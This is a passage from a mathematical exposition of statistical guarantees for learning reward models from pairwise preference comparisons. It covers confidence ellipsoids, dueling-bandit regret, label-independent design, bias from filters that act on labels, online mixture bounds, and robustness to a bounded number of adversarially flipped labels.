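and its expected value also stays at or below 1. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process of this kind ever exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, we therefore have, in all rounds up to $T$ at once,

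$$\|S_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\le \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\delta+\tfrac d4\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published the general form in 2011. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) restates it for any noise with sufficiently light tails.

To turn this into a statement about rewards, the proof uses the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_t$. The difference between predicted and true win probabilities, summed over the pairs, must then match $S_t$. Every slope of the sigmoid is at least the curvature constant $\gamma$, so with a small penalty on the length of the estimate,

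$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta^\star\|_{V_t}\le\beta:=\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\delta+\tfrac d4\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big)}+\sqrt\lambda\,B .$$

The vectors within this distance of $\hat\theta_t$ form the confidence ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons have covered well and wide in others. For any pair with feature difference $z$, the estimated reward difference is off by at most $\beta\|z\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. The developer has to keep the estimate within the range of rewards used to compute $\gamma$.

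### What adaptivity costs

For the ellipsoid as a whole, adaptivity adds only a logarithmic factor, replacing $d$ with $d\log(T/d)$. With 50 dimensions and 450,000 comparisons, the radius grows by a factor of about three. But the error bound for the reward difference of one particular pair can grow far more. Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, compares the standard error bounds for a single direction $v$ in linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1. For a design fixed in advance, the error is at most $\|v\|_{V^{-1}}\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$, where the square root doesn't depend on the dimension. The self-normalised bound replaces the square root with a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d\log(n/d)}$. In the same example, at 95% confidence, the factor is 2.7 for the fixed design and 21.5 for the self-normalised bound.

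Lattimore shows that the difference is real, not merely a weakness of the proof. In his construction, a coin toss decides whether all the coefficients are zero or the first is 1 and the other $d$ are random. The designer varies the other $d$ features on a fixed schedule and sets the first feature so that it exactly cancels the response predicted by the current estimates of the others. The data then look equally likely in both cases, so the statistician can't do better than guess 1/2 for the first coefficient, however long the experiment runs.

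If the schedule covers the $d$ features equally and $\lambda=1$, the best possible squared error, relative to $\|v\|^2_{V^{-1}}$, is

$$\frac{1+d\log(1+n/d)-d+d^2/(d+n)}{4}.$$

For $d=50$ and $n=450{,}000$ this is about 102, compared with 1 for ordinary least squares on a fixed design, so the typical error is ten times as large. Apart from the logarithm, this increase is the factor of $\sqrt d$ by which adaptivity can widen the error in a single direction.

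The theorem concerns numerical responses in continuous time, not Bradley-Terry labels, though Lattimore's discrete-time experiments suggest the same conclusion. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) proves a lower bound on interval width for a sequence of separate observations. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) also proves a lower bound on the width of any valid interval, and notes that its lower bound on the error fails in one dimension. These results describe worst cases. An ordinary active-learning algorithm isn't designed to cancel its own predictions so precisely, but a general proof can't rule it out.

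### From the ellipsoid to decision regret

Research on dueling bandits uses the ellipsoid to decide which responses to compare. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of its choice. In the dueling version, the learner chooses two options and sees which one wins. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) lets the options change from round to round. In each round, the learner sees a set of $K$ items described by their features, called the context, and picks two. The round's decision regret is the true reward of the best item minus the average true reward of the two picked.

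Their algorithm Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP) starts with random comparisons. It then keeps every item that could still be the best, meaning that its estimated reward advantage over each other item is positive after adding $\beta$ times the uncertainty of that advantage. It compares the two remaining items $a_t$ and $b_t$ whose reward difference has the largest uncertainty $\|z_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$.

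As long as $\theta^\star$ lies in the ellipsoid, the best item $a^\star$ passes this test. Item $a_t$ also passes, so its estimated disadvantage against $a^\star$ is at most $\beta$ times the uncertainty of that difference. The estimate can be wrong by up to the same amount, so the true disadvantage is at most $2\beta$ times that uncertainty. Since $a_t$ and $a^\star$ were also a permitted pair, their difference is no more uncertain than that of the chosen pair. The same argument applies to $b_t$, so the decision regret of the round is at most $2\beta\|z_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$.

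The last step is the elliptical potential lemma, which limits how often the learner can be very uncertain. Each comparison increases the determinant of the design by a known factor,

$$\det V_{t+1}=\det V_t\,\big(1+\|z_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\big).$$

Since $u\le2\log(1+u)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, the squared uncertainties add up to at most twice the growth of the log-determinant. That growth is limited because the trace of $V_t$ rises by at most 1 per round. Together,

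$$\sum_{t=1}^T\min\big(1,\|z_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\big)\le2\log\frac{\det V_{T+1}}{\lambda^d}\le2d\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

With 50 dimensions, 450,000 comparisons and $\lambda=1$, the sum is at most 910, an average of 0.002 per comparison. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the unsquared uncertainties add up to at most $\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/(d\lambda))}$. Multiplying by $2\beta$ gives total decision regret of order

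$$\frac{d\sqrt T\,\log T}{\gamma}.$$

One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the radius of the ellipsoid and one from the lemma.

The bound on average regret per comparison falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, but it starts very high. In Saha and Gopalan's setting, an item can be at most 2 worse than the best, and $\gamma$ can be as small as 0.018. With 50 features and the constants in their theorem, the bound drops below that maximum of 2 only after about half a billion comparisons.

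Decision regret measures the quality of the responses shown to judges during data collection, not the accuracy of the reward model. An algorithm that minimises regret soon stops comparing bad responses, so their rewards stay uncertain.

### When the exploration bonus is too small

In practice, people often shrink the multiplier $\beta$, and the proof above then fails because $\theta^\star$ may lie outside the ellipsoid. Ben Yahmed and colleagues consider a simpler problem, where the learner picks one option and sees a noisy numerical reward. They prove that replacing $\beta$ with any fixed $\alpha>0$ still gives decision regret of order $\tfrac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{dT}$, provided the set of options has a smoothly curved boundary. On a ball, for example, even a small bonus tilts each choice slightly towards poorly explored directions, and these tilts accumulate. The bound is smallest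 at $\alpha=\beta$ and about five times larger at $\alpha=\beta/10$.

A short list of candidate responses has no curved boundary, so the result gives a developer little justification for reducing the bonus when selecting from such a list. The same paper proves that for a two-dimensional polygon, a sufficiently small bonus leads to regret proportional to $T$ with constant probability.

### Which candidate sets the theorems allow

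The elliptical potential lemma holds for any sequence of pairs, but the full dueling-bandit theorems make different assumptions about the candidate sets. In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) drop Saha and Gopalan's assumption of independent contexts but add a geometric condition. Their algorithm, CoLSTIM, adds random noise to its estimated rewards to pick the first response, with more noise where it is less certain, and then picks the strongest challenger under optimistic estimates.

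| Algorithm | Decision regret, without logarithms of $T$ | May the candidate sets be adversarial? |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP (Saha and Gopalan) | $d\sqrt T$ | No, each set is an i.i.d. draw |
| Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel (Saha and Gopalan) | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ | No, each set is an i.i.d. draw |
| CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | $d\sqrt T$ | Any sequence, if every set spans the feature space |
| Sup-CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ | Any sequence fixed in advance, under the same condition |

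Bengs and colleagues cite a single-author 2021 paper by Saha for the first two algorithms. MaxInP needs i.i.d. sets only at the start, so that the random comparisons cover every direction. Adding $\lambda I$ to the design matrix, as in the derivation above, removes this requirement and allows an adversary who reacts to past labels.

The condition in CoLSTIM's theorem is hard to satisfy because each prompt's candidate vectors must span the $d$-dimensional feature space, which requires at least $d$ vectors. With 50 features, every prompt must therefore have at least 50 candidate responses. The theorem also needs a period of about $d^2\log T/\gamma^2$ random comparisons, or about 150 million with 50 features and $\gamma=0.018$.

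The two algorithms with the smaller bounds avoid the extra $\sqrt d$ factor from adaptivity by sorting comparisons into about $\log T$ stages. Whether a comparison enters a stage depends on how uncertain the pair is and on labels from other stages, but not on labels within that stage. The labels in a stage are therefore independent given the pairs, and a fixed-design bound applies. This independence fails if an adversary chooses candidate sets after seeing those labels, so the sequence of candidate sets must be fixed in advance. Lattimore notes that such methods generally perform worse in practice than the simpler algorithms, and Bengs and colleagues leave them out of their experiments for the same reason.

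Saha and Gopalan prove that no algorithm can achieve decision regret below order $\sqrt{dT}$. Bengs and colleagues show that this lower bound still holds if only the better of the two chosen responses counts. The bound rises to $d\sqrt T$ if each feature may be as large as 1, rather than the whole feature vector having length at most 1.

In simulations with 50 items and 10 features, averaged over 100 runs, CoLSTIM had lower decision regret than MaxInP in every scenario, and MaxInP was only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. MaxInP may have kept too many items in contention, since it always chooses the most uncertain remaining pair. CoLSTIM also took about 7 seconds to choose its pairs, compared with about 160 for MaxInP. The simulated contexts were random, so the experiment doesn't test either algorithm against an adversary.

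The simulations also replaced maximum likelihood with a one-pass update. Refitting by maximum likelihood after every label reprocesses all earlier comparisons, so each round takes more computation than the last. A one-pass update takes a single gradient step using only the newest comparison. Bengs and colleagues saw little difference in regret between the two methods. Their theorem doesn't cover the one-pass update, because the derivation of the ellipsoid relies on the gradient being zero at the estimate, and one gradient step doesn't achieve that.

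### Choices from more than two responses

The argument extends to judges who pick the best of $K$ responses under the Plackett-Luce model. The literature usually describes a shop that displays up to $K$ products to a customer, who buys one or none. Regret is lost revenue, so it is again decision regret. *A Tractable Online Learning Algorithm for the Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandit* (2020) shows that the elliptical potential lemma holds almost unchanged, with a bound of $2d\log(1+KT/(d\lambda))$. With nine products per set, the bound in the example above rises from 910 to 1,130.

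Deriving a good confidence ellipsoid is harder. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, achieve decision regret of order $d\sqrt T$ with a computationally efficient algorithm. They also prove a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T/K}$ when all products earn the same revenue, which falls as the set size $K$ grows. Their confidence radius is of order $B\sqrt d\log t\log K$, where $B$ again bounds the length of $\theta^\star$. Lee and Oh (2025), in *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, reduce this to order $\sqrt{d\log t}+B\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, for $d=50$, $B=1$, nine products and 450,000 rounds, the radius falls from about 200 to 33. Both radii hold even if an adversary chooses the sets after seeing earlier answers.

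Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Online and Offline Algorithms for Contextual MNL*, combine a sharper confidence region with the stagewise approach to obtain regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log N}$ for $N$ available products. The apparent conflict with the $d\sqrt T$ lower bound that they attribute to Lee and Oh disappears once $N$ grows like $2^d$, because $\log N$ is then proportional to $d$. With 50 features and 50 responses to choose from, the stagewise rate is smaller than $d\sqrt T$ by a factor of about 3.6. As in other stagewise methods, labels within a stage must stay independent. *Contextual Multinomial Logit Bandits with General Value Functions* (2024) instead allows adversarial contexts and rewards through a reduction to online regression.

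### Choosing pairs before seeing any labels

A developer who wants an accurate reward model, and doesn't mind showing judges some bad responses, can often avoid the weaker guarantees that come with adaptive selection. The uncertainty $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ depends on the features but not on the labels, so the developer can plan all the comparisons before collecting any labels, and the fixed-design bounds then apply.

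An optimal design makes the most uncertain pair as certain as possible. With the normalised design matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $\|z\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ over the training pairs is $d$, because it equals the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$. The most uncertain pair must therefore have a value of at least $d$. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, some design achieves exactly $d$ for that pair if comparisons can be repeated in any proportion.

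The chain of five equally good responses spans four dimensions, but its two end responses had a value of 16. If the developer spreads the same 400 comparisons evenly over all ten pairs, every pair has a value of 4. The standard error for the two ends drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and the estimates for neighbouring pairs stay as precise as before. The gain can be much larger if random sampling rarely covers some feature. Suppose each pair differs in only one of 50 features, and one random pair in 1,000 differs in a particular feature. A plan that divides comparisons evenly among the features would test that feature in one comparison out of 50, so it would need a twentieth as many comparisons to estimate the feature's effect equally well.

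With 50 dimensions and reward differences of at most 2, large-sample theory predicts that about 48,000 comparisons under an optimal plan will bring the standard error of every pair's estimated reward difference to 0.1 or less. Theorems that hold at finite sample sizes require far more comparisons. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plan comparisons between whole sequences of actions in an environment whose dynamics are unknown. Their algorithm, REGIME, first learns those dynamics without labels. It then repeatedly selects the two policies whose expected features differ most in poorly covered directions and adds that difference to the design matrix. Judges label the pairs only after the algorithm has collected all of them, so they can work in parallel, and the reward is then estimated by maximum likelihood.

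The policy that REGIME returns comes within $\epsilon$ of the best in its class if the number of labels is of order

$$\frac{\lambda\kappa^2B^2R^2H^4d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ bounds the length of the features, $\lambda$ is at least $4HR^2$, and $\kappa=2+e^{2r_{\max}}+e^{-2r_{\max}}$ for total rewards up to $r_{\max}$. For one step, 50 features, $\epsilon=0.1$ and all other limits equal to 1, this is about 91 million labels before constants and logarithms. Much of the difference from 48,000 comes from the factor $d^2$. The proof multiplies the radius of the whole ellipsoid by the uncertainty of the worst direction, and each contributes $\sqrt d$ to the error.

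Most of the rest comes from the curvature constant. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) derives a fixed-design bound that uses the label variance of the option in question instead of the smallest variance anywhere. The paper applies this bound to pure exploration, where only the final choice matters. But its lower bound shows that the dependence on the smallest variance is unavoidable for some families of problems.

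The drawback of planning without labels is that the plan can't take the rewards into account. A label on two equally good responses carries about 38 times as much information about their reward difference as a label on two responses whose rewards differ by 5. The developer can partly overcome this by working in batches, using the labels from earlier batches to plan the next one and then estimating the rewards from the new batch alone. Given the earlier batches, the new batch is a fixed list of pairs with independent labels, so the fixed-design bound applies. If the last batch contains half of all comparisons, the error bound is wider by a factor of 1.4 than with all the data, compared with a factor of eight for the fully adaptive design in the earlier example.

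Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, also combine existing data with new queries. Their algorithm starts from existing comparisons, which may come from a rater of limited competence and cover the wrong behaviour, and then explores online. They prove a bound on the final policy's expected shortfall, averaged over a prior distribution of problems, and report better results than existing methods in simulations and image generation.

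### Filters that act on the labels

All these guarantees fail if the decision to keep a comparison depends on its own label. Suppose two responses are equally good, but an early reward model scores $a$ higher. The developer treats labels that contradict the model as probable mistakes and discards half of them. Of 100 comparisons, 50 wins and 25 losses for $a$ remain. The win rate of $a$ is now 2/3, and maximum likelihood fits a reward gap of $\log 2$, or 0.69, instead of 0. If the developer applies the filter again to the remaining data, the win rate rises to 80% and the gap to 1.39.

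In general, suppose a filter keeps a comparison with probability $k_w$ if $a$ wins and $k_l$ if $a$ loses. For a true reward gap $\Delta$,

$$P(a\text{ wins}\mid\text{kept})=\sigma\Big(\Delta+\log\frac{k_w}{k_l}\Big).$$

The label errors no longer have mean zero, so $S_t$ is no longer a martingale and drifts in one direction. More data shrinks the standard error without correcting the estimate. After 10,000 retained comparisons in the example, the fitted gap is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.02, so the true gap of zero is more than 30 standard errors away.

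Several common ways of cleaning data have this form. Keeping only comparisons on which two judges agree makes $k_w/k_l$ equal to the odds that $a$ wins, so that filter doubles every reward gap. Dropping ties and slight preferences also exaggerates the gaps, but not by a constant factor. Suppose a judge perceives the reward difference with logistic noise, which gives Bradley-Terry labels, and the developer drops every comparison whose perceived difference is below 1 in absolute value. A true gap of 1 then becomes 1.43, and a gap of 3 becomes 3.89. Best-of-$N$ selection can cause the same problem.

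If the developer knows both probabilities, adding $\log(k_w/k_l)$ to the reward difference inside the sigmoid during training corrects the bias. This doesn't work for a filter that discards every contradictory label, since $k_l$ is then zero and the remaining data contain only wins for $a$. A more robust solution is to use one judge's answer to decide whether to keep a pair, and train only on the answer of a second, independent judge. The choice of pair can then depend on the first answer in any way without biasing the second.

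## Guarantees when pairs and answers may both be arbitrary

The theorems for adaptively chosen pairs fail when the labels are not drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. Another family of results assumes nothing about the labels. An adversary may choose both the pairs and the labels in response to everything the learner has predicted so far. These results bound the learner's prediction regret against the single reward function that best fits the labels in hindsight.

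### The Bayesian mixture

In each round, the learner receives a pair of responses and assigns each a probability of winning. It then receives the label and incurs the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that label, measured in nats. Maximum likelihood minimises the same loss, but only after all the labels have been collected.

Suppose the learner has $N$ candidate reward functions and starts with equal weight on each. In every round it predicts the weighted average of their probabilities. After seeing the label $y_t$, it multiplies each function's weight by the probability $p_r(y_t)$ that function assigned to the label, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, with two candidates, one might score response $a$ one point above $b$ and the other $b$ one point above $a$. The learner's first forecast that $a$ wins is then 50%. If $a$ does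 win, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the next forecast for the same pair is 61%.

Multiplying the learner's predictions $\hat p_t(y_t)$ over all rounds makes the rescaling cancel, which leaves

$$\prod_{t=1}^T \hat p_t(y_t)=\frac1N\sum_r\prod_{t=1}^T p_r(y_t)\;\ge\;\frac1N\max_r\prod_{t=1}^T p_r(y_t).$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives a prediction regret of at most $\ln N$. The proof does not depend on how the pairs or labels were generated, so the bound holds for every sequence. It also holds for choices from more than two responses, because the proof uses only the probability each function assigns to the observed answer.

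With about a million candidates ($2^{20}$), the total regret is at most 13.9 nats, or 0.0014 nats per comparison over 10,000 comparisons. For scale, always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats per comparison. Doubling the number of candidates adds 0.69 nats to the bound on total regret, regardless of the sequence's length. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) derive the bound in *Logistic Regression* as a special case of Vovk's 1995 aggregating algorithm, which combines predictions in this way for a broader class of losses.

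### Linear rewards

A linear reward model has infinitely many candidate parameter vectors, but neighbouring vectors make almost the same predictions. Let feature differences have length at most 1 and parameter vectors length at most $B$, so that reward differences are at most $B$. The learner spreads its initial weight evenly over this ball. Shrinking the ball by a factor $\epsilon$ towards the best vector leaves a region with a share $\epsilon^d$ of the weight, in which no reward difference is off by more than $2\epsilon B$. The regret is therefore at most $d\ln(1/\epsilon)+2\epsilon BT$, and choosing $\epsilon=d/(2BT)$ gives

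$$d\Big(1+\ln\frac{2BT}{d}\Big).$$

With 50 features, 450,000 comparisons and reward differences of up to 2, the bound is 575 nats, or 0.0013 per comparison. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that has a larger constant but also covers choices among several options.

Raising the range of reward differences from 2 to 10 increases the bound by 14%. For fixed lists, the same change multiplies the data requirement by 5.3 million, because different large reward gaps predict nearly the same win rate, so confusing them adds almost nothing to the log loss. Foster and colleagues also show that the remaining logarithmic dependence on $B$ is unavoidable for large $B$.

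### The price of a single parameter vector

The mixture's predictions generally don't correspond to any single reward function. Suppose the mixture puts half its weight on a reward function that assigns 4, 2 and 0 to three responses, and half on one that assigns them equal rewards. It then predicts a 69% chance that the first response is preferred to the second, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.80, and the same chance that the second is preferred to the third. If these gaps came from a single reward function, the first response's reward would be 1.60 above the third's. But the mixture predicts a 74% chance that the first is preferred to the third, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05.

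An ordinary reward model must fix one parameter vector before the next pair arrives. Under this constraint, online gradient descent has prediction regret of order $B\sqrt T$, and Online Newton Step, a second-order method, has regret of order $d\,e^B\log T$. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, show that the choice between a slow rate in $T$ and an exponential factor in $B$ is largely unavoidable. With two or more features and $T$ no larger than order $e^B$, every such learner can have regret of order $\sqrt{BT}$. For $B=10$ and 10,000 comparisons, that is about 316 nats, ignoring constants, compared with 25 for the mixture with two features.

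Their construction uses two kinds of comparison that pull the parameter vector in opposite directions and occur almost equally often. A tiny difference in frequency determines where the best vector lies. Near that vector the loss is almost a straight line, so even a slight misjudgement of the frequencies increases the loss noticeably. Detecting a difference of $\epsilon$ takes about $B/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. The online version of the result allows fractional labels. With preference data, fractional labels hardly strengthen the adversary, who can get the same effect from a pair of more similar responses.

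*On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) points out that the lower bound also requires labels that no reward function in the class can explain. When the labels do follow a Bradley-Terry model, a single vector may do much better. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) likewise finds that the mixture's advantage over learners restricted to the model class appears when the class does not contain the true model.

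The mixture is slow to compute. Foster and colleagues show how to approximate it in polynomial time by random sampling, but say the algorithm isn't practical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) gives a faster algorithm, which refits the model before predicting each label, as though the judge had already given both possible answers to the new pair. Because the fitted vector depends on the new pair, the result is still not a single reward function. A developer who averages the probabilities of eight finished reward models also gets a valid bound of 2.1 nats, but only relative to the best of those eight.

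### From a sequence to new comparisons

A learner can have small prediction regret and still predict badly. If the labels are coin flips, every reward function predicts badly, and a learner that always predicts 50% has no regret. The bound also doesn't identify a reward function. An adversary can present the same pair 10,000 times, and the learner will predict it well without learning anything about other responses. The next pair can also be unlike all earlier ones, for example if the first 10,000 comparisons test style and the next tests factual accuracy.

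Online-to-batch conversion turns regret into a guarantee on new pairs by bringing back the i.i.d. assumption. The developer runs the online learner once through the data, saves its predictor before each round, and picks one of the $T$ saved predictors at random. The predictor saved before round $t$ has seen only the first $t-1$ comparisons. If comparisons are i.i.d., comparison $t$ is therefore a fresh test of it, and its expected loss there equals its expected loss on any future comparison. Averaging over all rounds gives

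$$\mathbb E[\text{loss on a new comparison}]-\min_r\mathbb E[\text{loss of }r]\le\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]}{T}.$$

The developer can also average the saved predictors' probabilities, since log loss is convex in the forecast.

For the million candidates and 10,000 comparisons, the expected excess loss is at most 0.0014 nats. If one candidate is the true reward function, the predicted win probabilities have a root-mean-square error of at most 2.6 percentage points. This bound holds on average over possible datasets. Foster and colleagues need a more complicated procedure to get a comparable rate, of order $d\log(BT)/T$, with high probability.

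Without the i.i.d. assumption, the argument fails at its first step. If an adversary chooses comparison $t$ after studying the current predictor, that comparison is not a representative test of the predictor and need not be related to future comparisons.

### Honest labels on adversarial pairs

A middle case keeps the labels honest but lets an adversary choose every pair. Suppose one of the $N$ candidates is the true reward function, with win probability $p^\star_t$ for the pair in round $t$. The learner's expected excess log loss in that round is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least twice the squared error of the predicted probability $\hat p_t$. Summing over rounds gives

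$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T(\hat p_t-p_t^\star)^2\le\tfrac12\ln N.$$

For a million candidates, the right-hand side is 6.9, so on average at most 693 predictions can be off by more than ten percentage points, even if the adversary presents a billion pairs.

A version with high probability uses the squared Hellinger distance, $H_t^2=\sum_y\big(\sqrt{\hat p_t(y)}-\sqrt{p_t^\star(y)}\big)^2$. With an honest label, the ratio $\sqrt{\hat p_t(y_t)/p_t^\star(y_t)}$ has mean $1-H_t^2/2$, which is at most $e^{-H_t^2/2}$. The product over all rounds of this ratio times $e^{H_t^2/2}$ therefore has mean at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms yields

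$$\sum_{t=1}^T H_t^2\le\mathrm{Reg}_T+2\ln\frac1\delta .$$

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) use this conversion to turn online predictors into estimators for decision problems. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) uses it with Vovk's algorithm and a slightly looser bound of $2\ln(N/\delta)$. In the example, the sum is at most 23.1 with 99% probability, so at most about 2,300 errors can exceed ten points.

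The bound doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. It also applies to win probabilities, so the curvature problem returns when someone computes reward differences from them. Predicting 60% when the true probability is 50% makes the reward difference wrong by 0.41, while predicting 89% when the true probability is 99% makes it wrong by 2.5.

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses a bound of this type for dueling bandits with $K$ possible responses per prompt. Decision regret is the margin by which the learner's choices would lose, on average, to the best opponent for that prompt. Preferences may be cyclic, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$, so the learner has to randomise. The true preferences must lie in a known class of functions but need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The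 predictor minimises squared error instead of log loss.

Let $\hat Y[i,b]$ be the predicted probability that $i$ beats $b$ minus the predicted probability that it loses. The algorithm draws both responses independently from a distribution $p$ that satisfies, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_b\hat Y[i,b]\,p[b]+\frac{2}{\eta\,p[i]}\le\frac{5K}{\eta}.$$

According to the predictions, no response can then beat the learner's own distribution by much. The second term keeps every response in play: one that the predictor expects to lose by $g$ on average still appears with probability at least $2/(5K+\eta g)$. If the predictor underrates a response, comparisons will therefore expose the error. The decision regret of each round is at most $\eta/4$ times the expected squared prediction error, plus $5K/\eta$. Adding up the rounds and choosing $\eta$ well gives total decision regret of at most

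$$\sqrt{5KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)},$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ bounds the predictor's regret in squared error.

With four responses, 10,000 rounds and a squared-error regret of 28, the bound is 0.24 per round. At that bound, the best opponent would win about 62% of comparisons with the learner's choices. A response with a predicted average disadvantage of 0.5 would still appear in about 2% of draws. Saha and Krishnamurthy assume i.i.d. prompts, but the single-round inequality holds for any prompt. They also show that if the true preferences lie outside the class, no algorithm can guarantee that this kind of decision regret grows more slowly than $T$.

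### What independent data can teach but a sequence can't

The mixture bound becomes infinite when the list of candidates is infinite. Linear rewards avoid this problem because nearby parameter vectors give similar predictions, but other simple classes do not avoid it. For example, suppose judges compare each response with a fixed reference answer and always prefer the response if its length, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below some unknown cutoff. Each possible cutoff defines one candidate function.

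This class is easy to learn from independent data. After $n$ comparisons, the cutoff must lie between the longest accepted and the shortest rejected response. The learner can err on a new response only if its length falls in that interval. Among $n+1$ independent responses, at most two lie next to the cutoff, and each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the new one, so the error probability is at most $2/(n+1)$. With 10,000 comparisons, this bound is about 0.02%.

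An adversary who picks the lengths can make any learner's prediction regret grow in proportion to $T$. The adversary starts with a response of length 0.5, tosses a fair coin for the label, and continues in whichever half of the interval still contains possible cutoffs, always choosing the midpoint of what remains. Because each label is a coin toss, the learner loses at least 0.69 nats per round on average, yet some cutoff always explains every label perfectly. If there are only $2^{20}$ possible cutoffs, only one remains after 20 rounds. The learner's expected loss by then is at least $20\ln2$, or 13.9 nats, so the mixture bound can't be improved for this class.

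The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of rounds in a row that an adversary can make the learner's prediction wrong while keeping all the answers consistent with some member of the class. Cutoffs have infinite Littlestone dimension, but their VC dimension, which governs learning from independent data, is 1.

A smoothed adversary lies between these cases. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution and the pair is drawn from it. The distribution may depend on the whole history, but can't give any set of pairs more than $1/\rho$ times its probability under a fixed base distribution. When $\rho=1$, the pairs are independent draws from the base distribution, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 they become arbitrary. The labels may be arbitrary throughout.

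For example, suppose $\rho=1\%$, there are 10,000 rounds, and each cutoff function predicts its preferred answer with 99% probability, so that a single mistake has finite loss. The learner divides the lengths into 100 million cells of equal base probability and runs the mixture over only the cell boundaries. A cutoff and its nearest boundary disagree only on responses within one cell. In each round, the adversary's response lands in a given cell with probability at most one in a million, so the chance that any cell receives four or more responses is about 0.04%. If none does, the best cutoff disagrees with its boundary at most three times, and each disagreement adds at most 4.6 nats. The mixture adds $\ln(10^8)=18.4$ nats, so prediction regret is at most 32 nats, compared with thousands against the fully adversarial sequence.

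Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a general result of this kind for classification, with a regret bound of order $\sqrt{vT\log(1/\rho)}$ for a class of VC dimension $v$, up to further logarithmic factors. The bound grows slowly as $\rho$ shrinks, but it doesn't cover a specific response written by hand, because that choice isn't smoothed.

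### A limited number of false labels

In many threats to a preference dataset, only a minority of the labels are dishonest. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study this kind of threat for linear rewards. The adversary sees both the chosen pair and the judge's true answer, and may flip up to $C$ labels in total. Ordinary label noise doesn't count towards $C$.

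A flipped label does the most damage on a pair in a poorly explored direction, where few other comparisons can correct it. The algorithm therefore gives each comparison the weight

$$w_t=\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha}{\|z_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}}\Big\}$$

in the likelihood, where $\|z_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ is again the uncertainty of the pair, now computed from the weighted design matrix. One flip can then shift the estimate by at most about $\alpha$, measured in the norm of the confidence ellipsoid, and $C$ flips by at most $\alpha C$. Choosing $\alpha$ proportional to $\sqrt d/C$ keeps the total shift no larger than the error from ordinary noise. The weights depend only on the features, so they don't bias the honest labels. Apart from logarithms, decision regret is at most of order

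$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the curvature constant. An earlier method for linear bandits had regret of order $dC\sqrt T$, in which corruption multiplied the whole bound.

Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the hardest choice of link function, the function that replaces the sigmoid. The factor $1/\gamma$ follows from a simple calculation. If two responses differ in reward by a small amount $\Delta$ and the link function has slope $\gamma$, the better one wins with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma\Delta$. Flipping a share $\gamma\Delta$ of all labels makes the two look equally good. The learner then loses up to $\Delta$ per round while the adversary flips an average of only $\gamma\Delta$ labels per round, so each flip causes up to $1/\gamma$ in regret.

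For the sigmoid, a refined algorithm removes the factor $1/\gamma$ from the term that grows with $T$. The factor remains in the corruption term because the adversary can choose to flip answers only on pairs where one response is strongly favored.

The tolerable number of flips is small. With 50 features and 450,000 comparisons, the corruption term exceeds the other term at 671 flips, about 0.15% of the labels. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, total regret under Di and colleagues' definition can't exceed 1.8 million. Ignoring constants, the corruption term alone reaches that limit when the adversary flips about 0.8% of the labels.

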